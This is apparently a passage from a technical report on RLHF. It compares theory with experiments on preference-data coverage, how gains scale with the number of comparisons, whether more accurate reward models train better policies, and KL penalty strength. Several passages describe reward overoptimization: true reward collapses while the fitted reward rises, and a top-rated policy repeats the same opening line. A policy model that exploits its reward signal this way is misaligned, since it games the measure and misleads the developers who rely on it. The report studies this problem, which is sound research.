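| 4 | 5.57 | 2.71 | 0.14 |

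At first the policy mainly shifts from B to A, and the data measures the difference between those two well. Later it shifts to C, and the true reward collapses while the fitted reward keeps rising. Ordinary fitting has thus produced the error-regret mismatch described earlier. To fix this, *Iterative Data Smoothing* gradually replaces the recorded winners with the model's own predicted probabilities, so that a pair with very few comparisons hardly affects the fit.

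Developers collect data in ways that fit the theory's emphasis on coverage. Lambert reports that they try to collect comparisons on responses from the model they are training or a closely related one, and that Llama 2's developers gathered data in 14 stages. This resembles the two-round scheme of Zhao and colleagues, in which people judge responses from a partly trained policy.

Best-of-N selection, in which the reward model picks the highest-scoring of N responses from an unchanged policy, provides a rough test of coverage. No response can become more than N times as likely as before, so coverage can't get arbitrarily bad. Malik and colleagues found that reward models' scores on their benchmark predicted best-of-N results well. The scores were less reliable for reinforcement learning, which has no such limit. There, performance could drop sharply when the reward model and the policy came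 from different model lineages. This pattern is consistent with the prediction about coverage, but the experiment varied the reward model's lineage, not the responses that people compared.

### How much does more data help?

Aouad and colleagues measured the effect of data size that Gao and colleagues had left unclear. They first derived a limit on how much reward a policy can gain over its starting point. In their model, the responses' rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most D from the start. After n comparisons,

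$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\ \log(1+2pn)\}}.$$

The term with n comes from the limited number of relevant responses in the comparisons. The comparisons involve at most 2n responses, of which about 2pn are relevant to the prompt. They provide no information about other responses, so the policy can at best pick the top one of those 2pn. The largest of m normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, and here m is about 2pn. The term with D follows from a similar argument about how far a policy must move to favor high rewards.

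Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and used them for best-of-N selection, choosing the best N for each. The peak gain in gold reward was close to linear in √(log n). For the smallest reward model, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √n and 57.1% for n. A fit in log n explained 99.0%, and the two fits were distinguishable only for the larger reward models.

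More data helps, as every guarantee implies, but apparently more slowly than the guarantees suggest. If the shortfall from the best policy shrank like 1/√n, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons would bring 72% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000. On the √(log n) curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted, it brings 41%. They did not fit a 1/√n curve, but one would explain only about 89% of the variation in measurements that lay exactly on their √(log n) curve.

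The theorems that give the 1/√n rate assume a fixed number of features and many more comparisons than features. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, responses share no features, so new comparisons mostly introduce new unknowns. Large language models may be closer to that situation. If so, the gain grows slowly with more comparisons. Ignoring constants, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take 10¹² of them. The evidence for this comes from AI labels and from selection without policy training, and Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and trained policies as the next tests.

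### Does an accurate reward model train a good policy?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models.

Experiments by Raychev and colleagues show that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Their judges read two stories and named the better one. At every size, judges that reasoned first were more accurate than judges that answered directly. The researchers then trained policies in rounds, with a judge choosing between two new stories from the current policy each time. The less accurate direct judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. At the peak, the policies trained with direct judges led by an average of 126 Elo points, which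 corresponds to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons.

The same thing happened within a single training run, where a judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. This comparison is cleaner than the one between the two kinds of judge, which also differed in how the researchers had trained them.

However, the model that scored the policies also answered directly, so it may have favored policies trained by similar judges. When a different model compared stories from the two groups, it preferred those from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. Highly rated policies could also write poorly. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the top-rated policy began with the same line.

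Other studies find that the link depends on how one measures the reward model:

- *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on one benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained more than 60%.
- *R-Align* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.37 between accuracy and policy quality. A stricter score, which also checks the judge's reasoning, had a correlation of 0.95. The judges' accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.
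- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its benchmark predicts both best-of-N and reinforcement-learning results better than other benchmarks do.

Researchers who propose a measure have an interest in showing that it works, so independent checks would be valuable. Still, the results fit the theory. Accuracy counts a misordered pair equally whether its rewards differ by 0.01 or by 10, and a test set of existing responses doesn't show how the reward model will score the responses that training produces. The Lipschitz bounds require the error in reward differences to be small on the responses that the policies give. None of these studies measured that error, so they show that developers can't rely on test-set accuracy as a shortcut, but they don't refute the bounds.

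### Does a stronger KL penalty help?

According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations include a KL penalty as of 2026. The fast-rate theorems predict that a stronger penalty reduces the number of choices needed to reach a given regularized loss. They don't predict that a stronger penalty raises true reward, and in the only direct test covered in this report, it lowered measured quality.

Raychev and colleagues varied the coefficient β in direct preference optimization, which plays the same role as 1/η. Weakening the penalty from β = 0.1 to β = 0.002 raised the policy's peak rating from 357 to 1,122, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than β = 0.01. The smoothed KL divergence was only 0.06 at the peak for β = 0.1 and 0.89 at the peak for β = 0.002, so these policies had probably not moved far enough for overoptimization to begin. In the example with A, B and C, true reward similarly rises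 until η is about 2, then falls.

These experiments do not test the fast rate. Doing so would require measuring the regularized loss, including the penalty, at several dataset sizes. The limit derived by Aouad and colleagues gives a rough rule for setting the penalty. The useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies moving about 2.3 units further from the reference policy.
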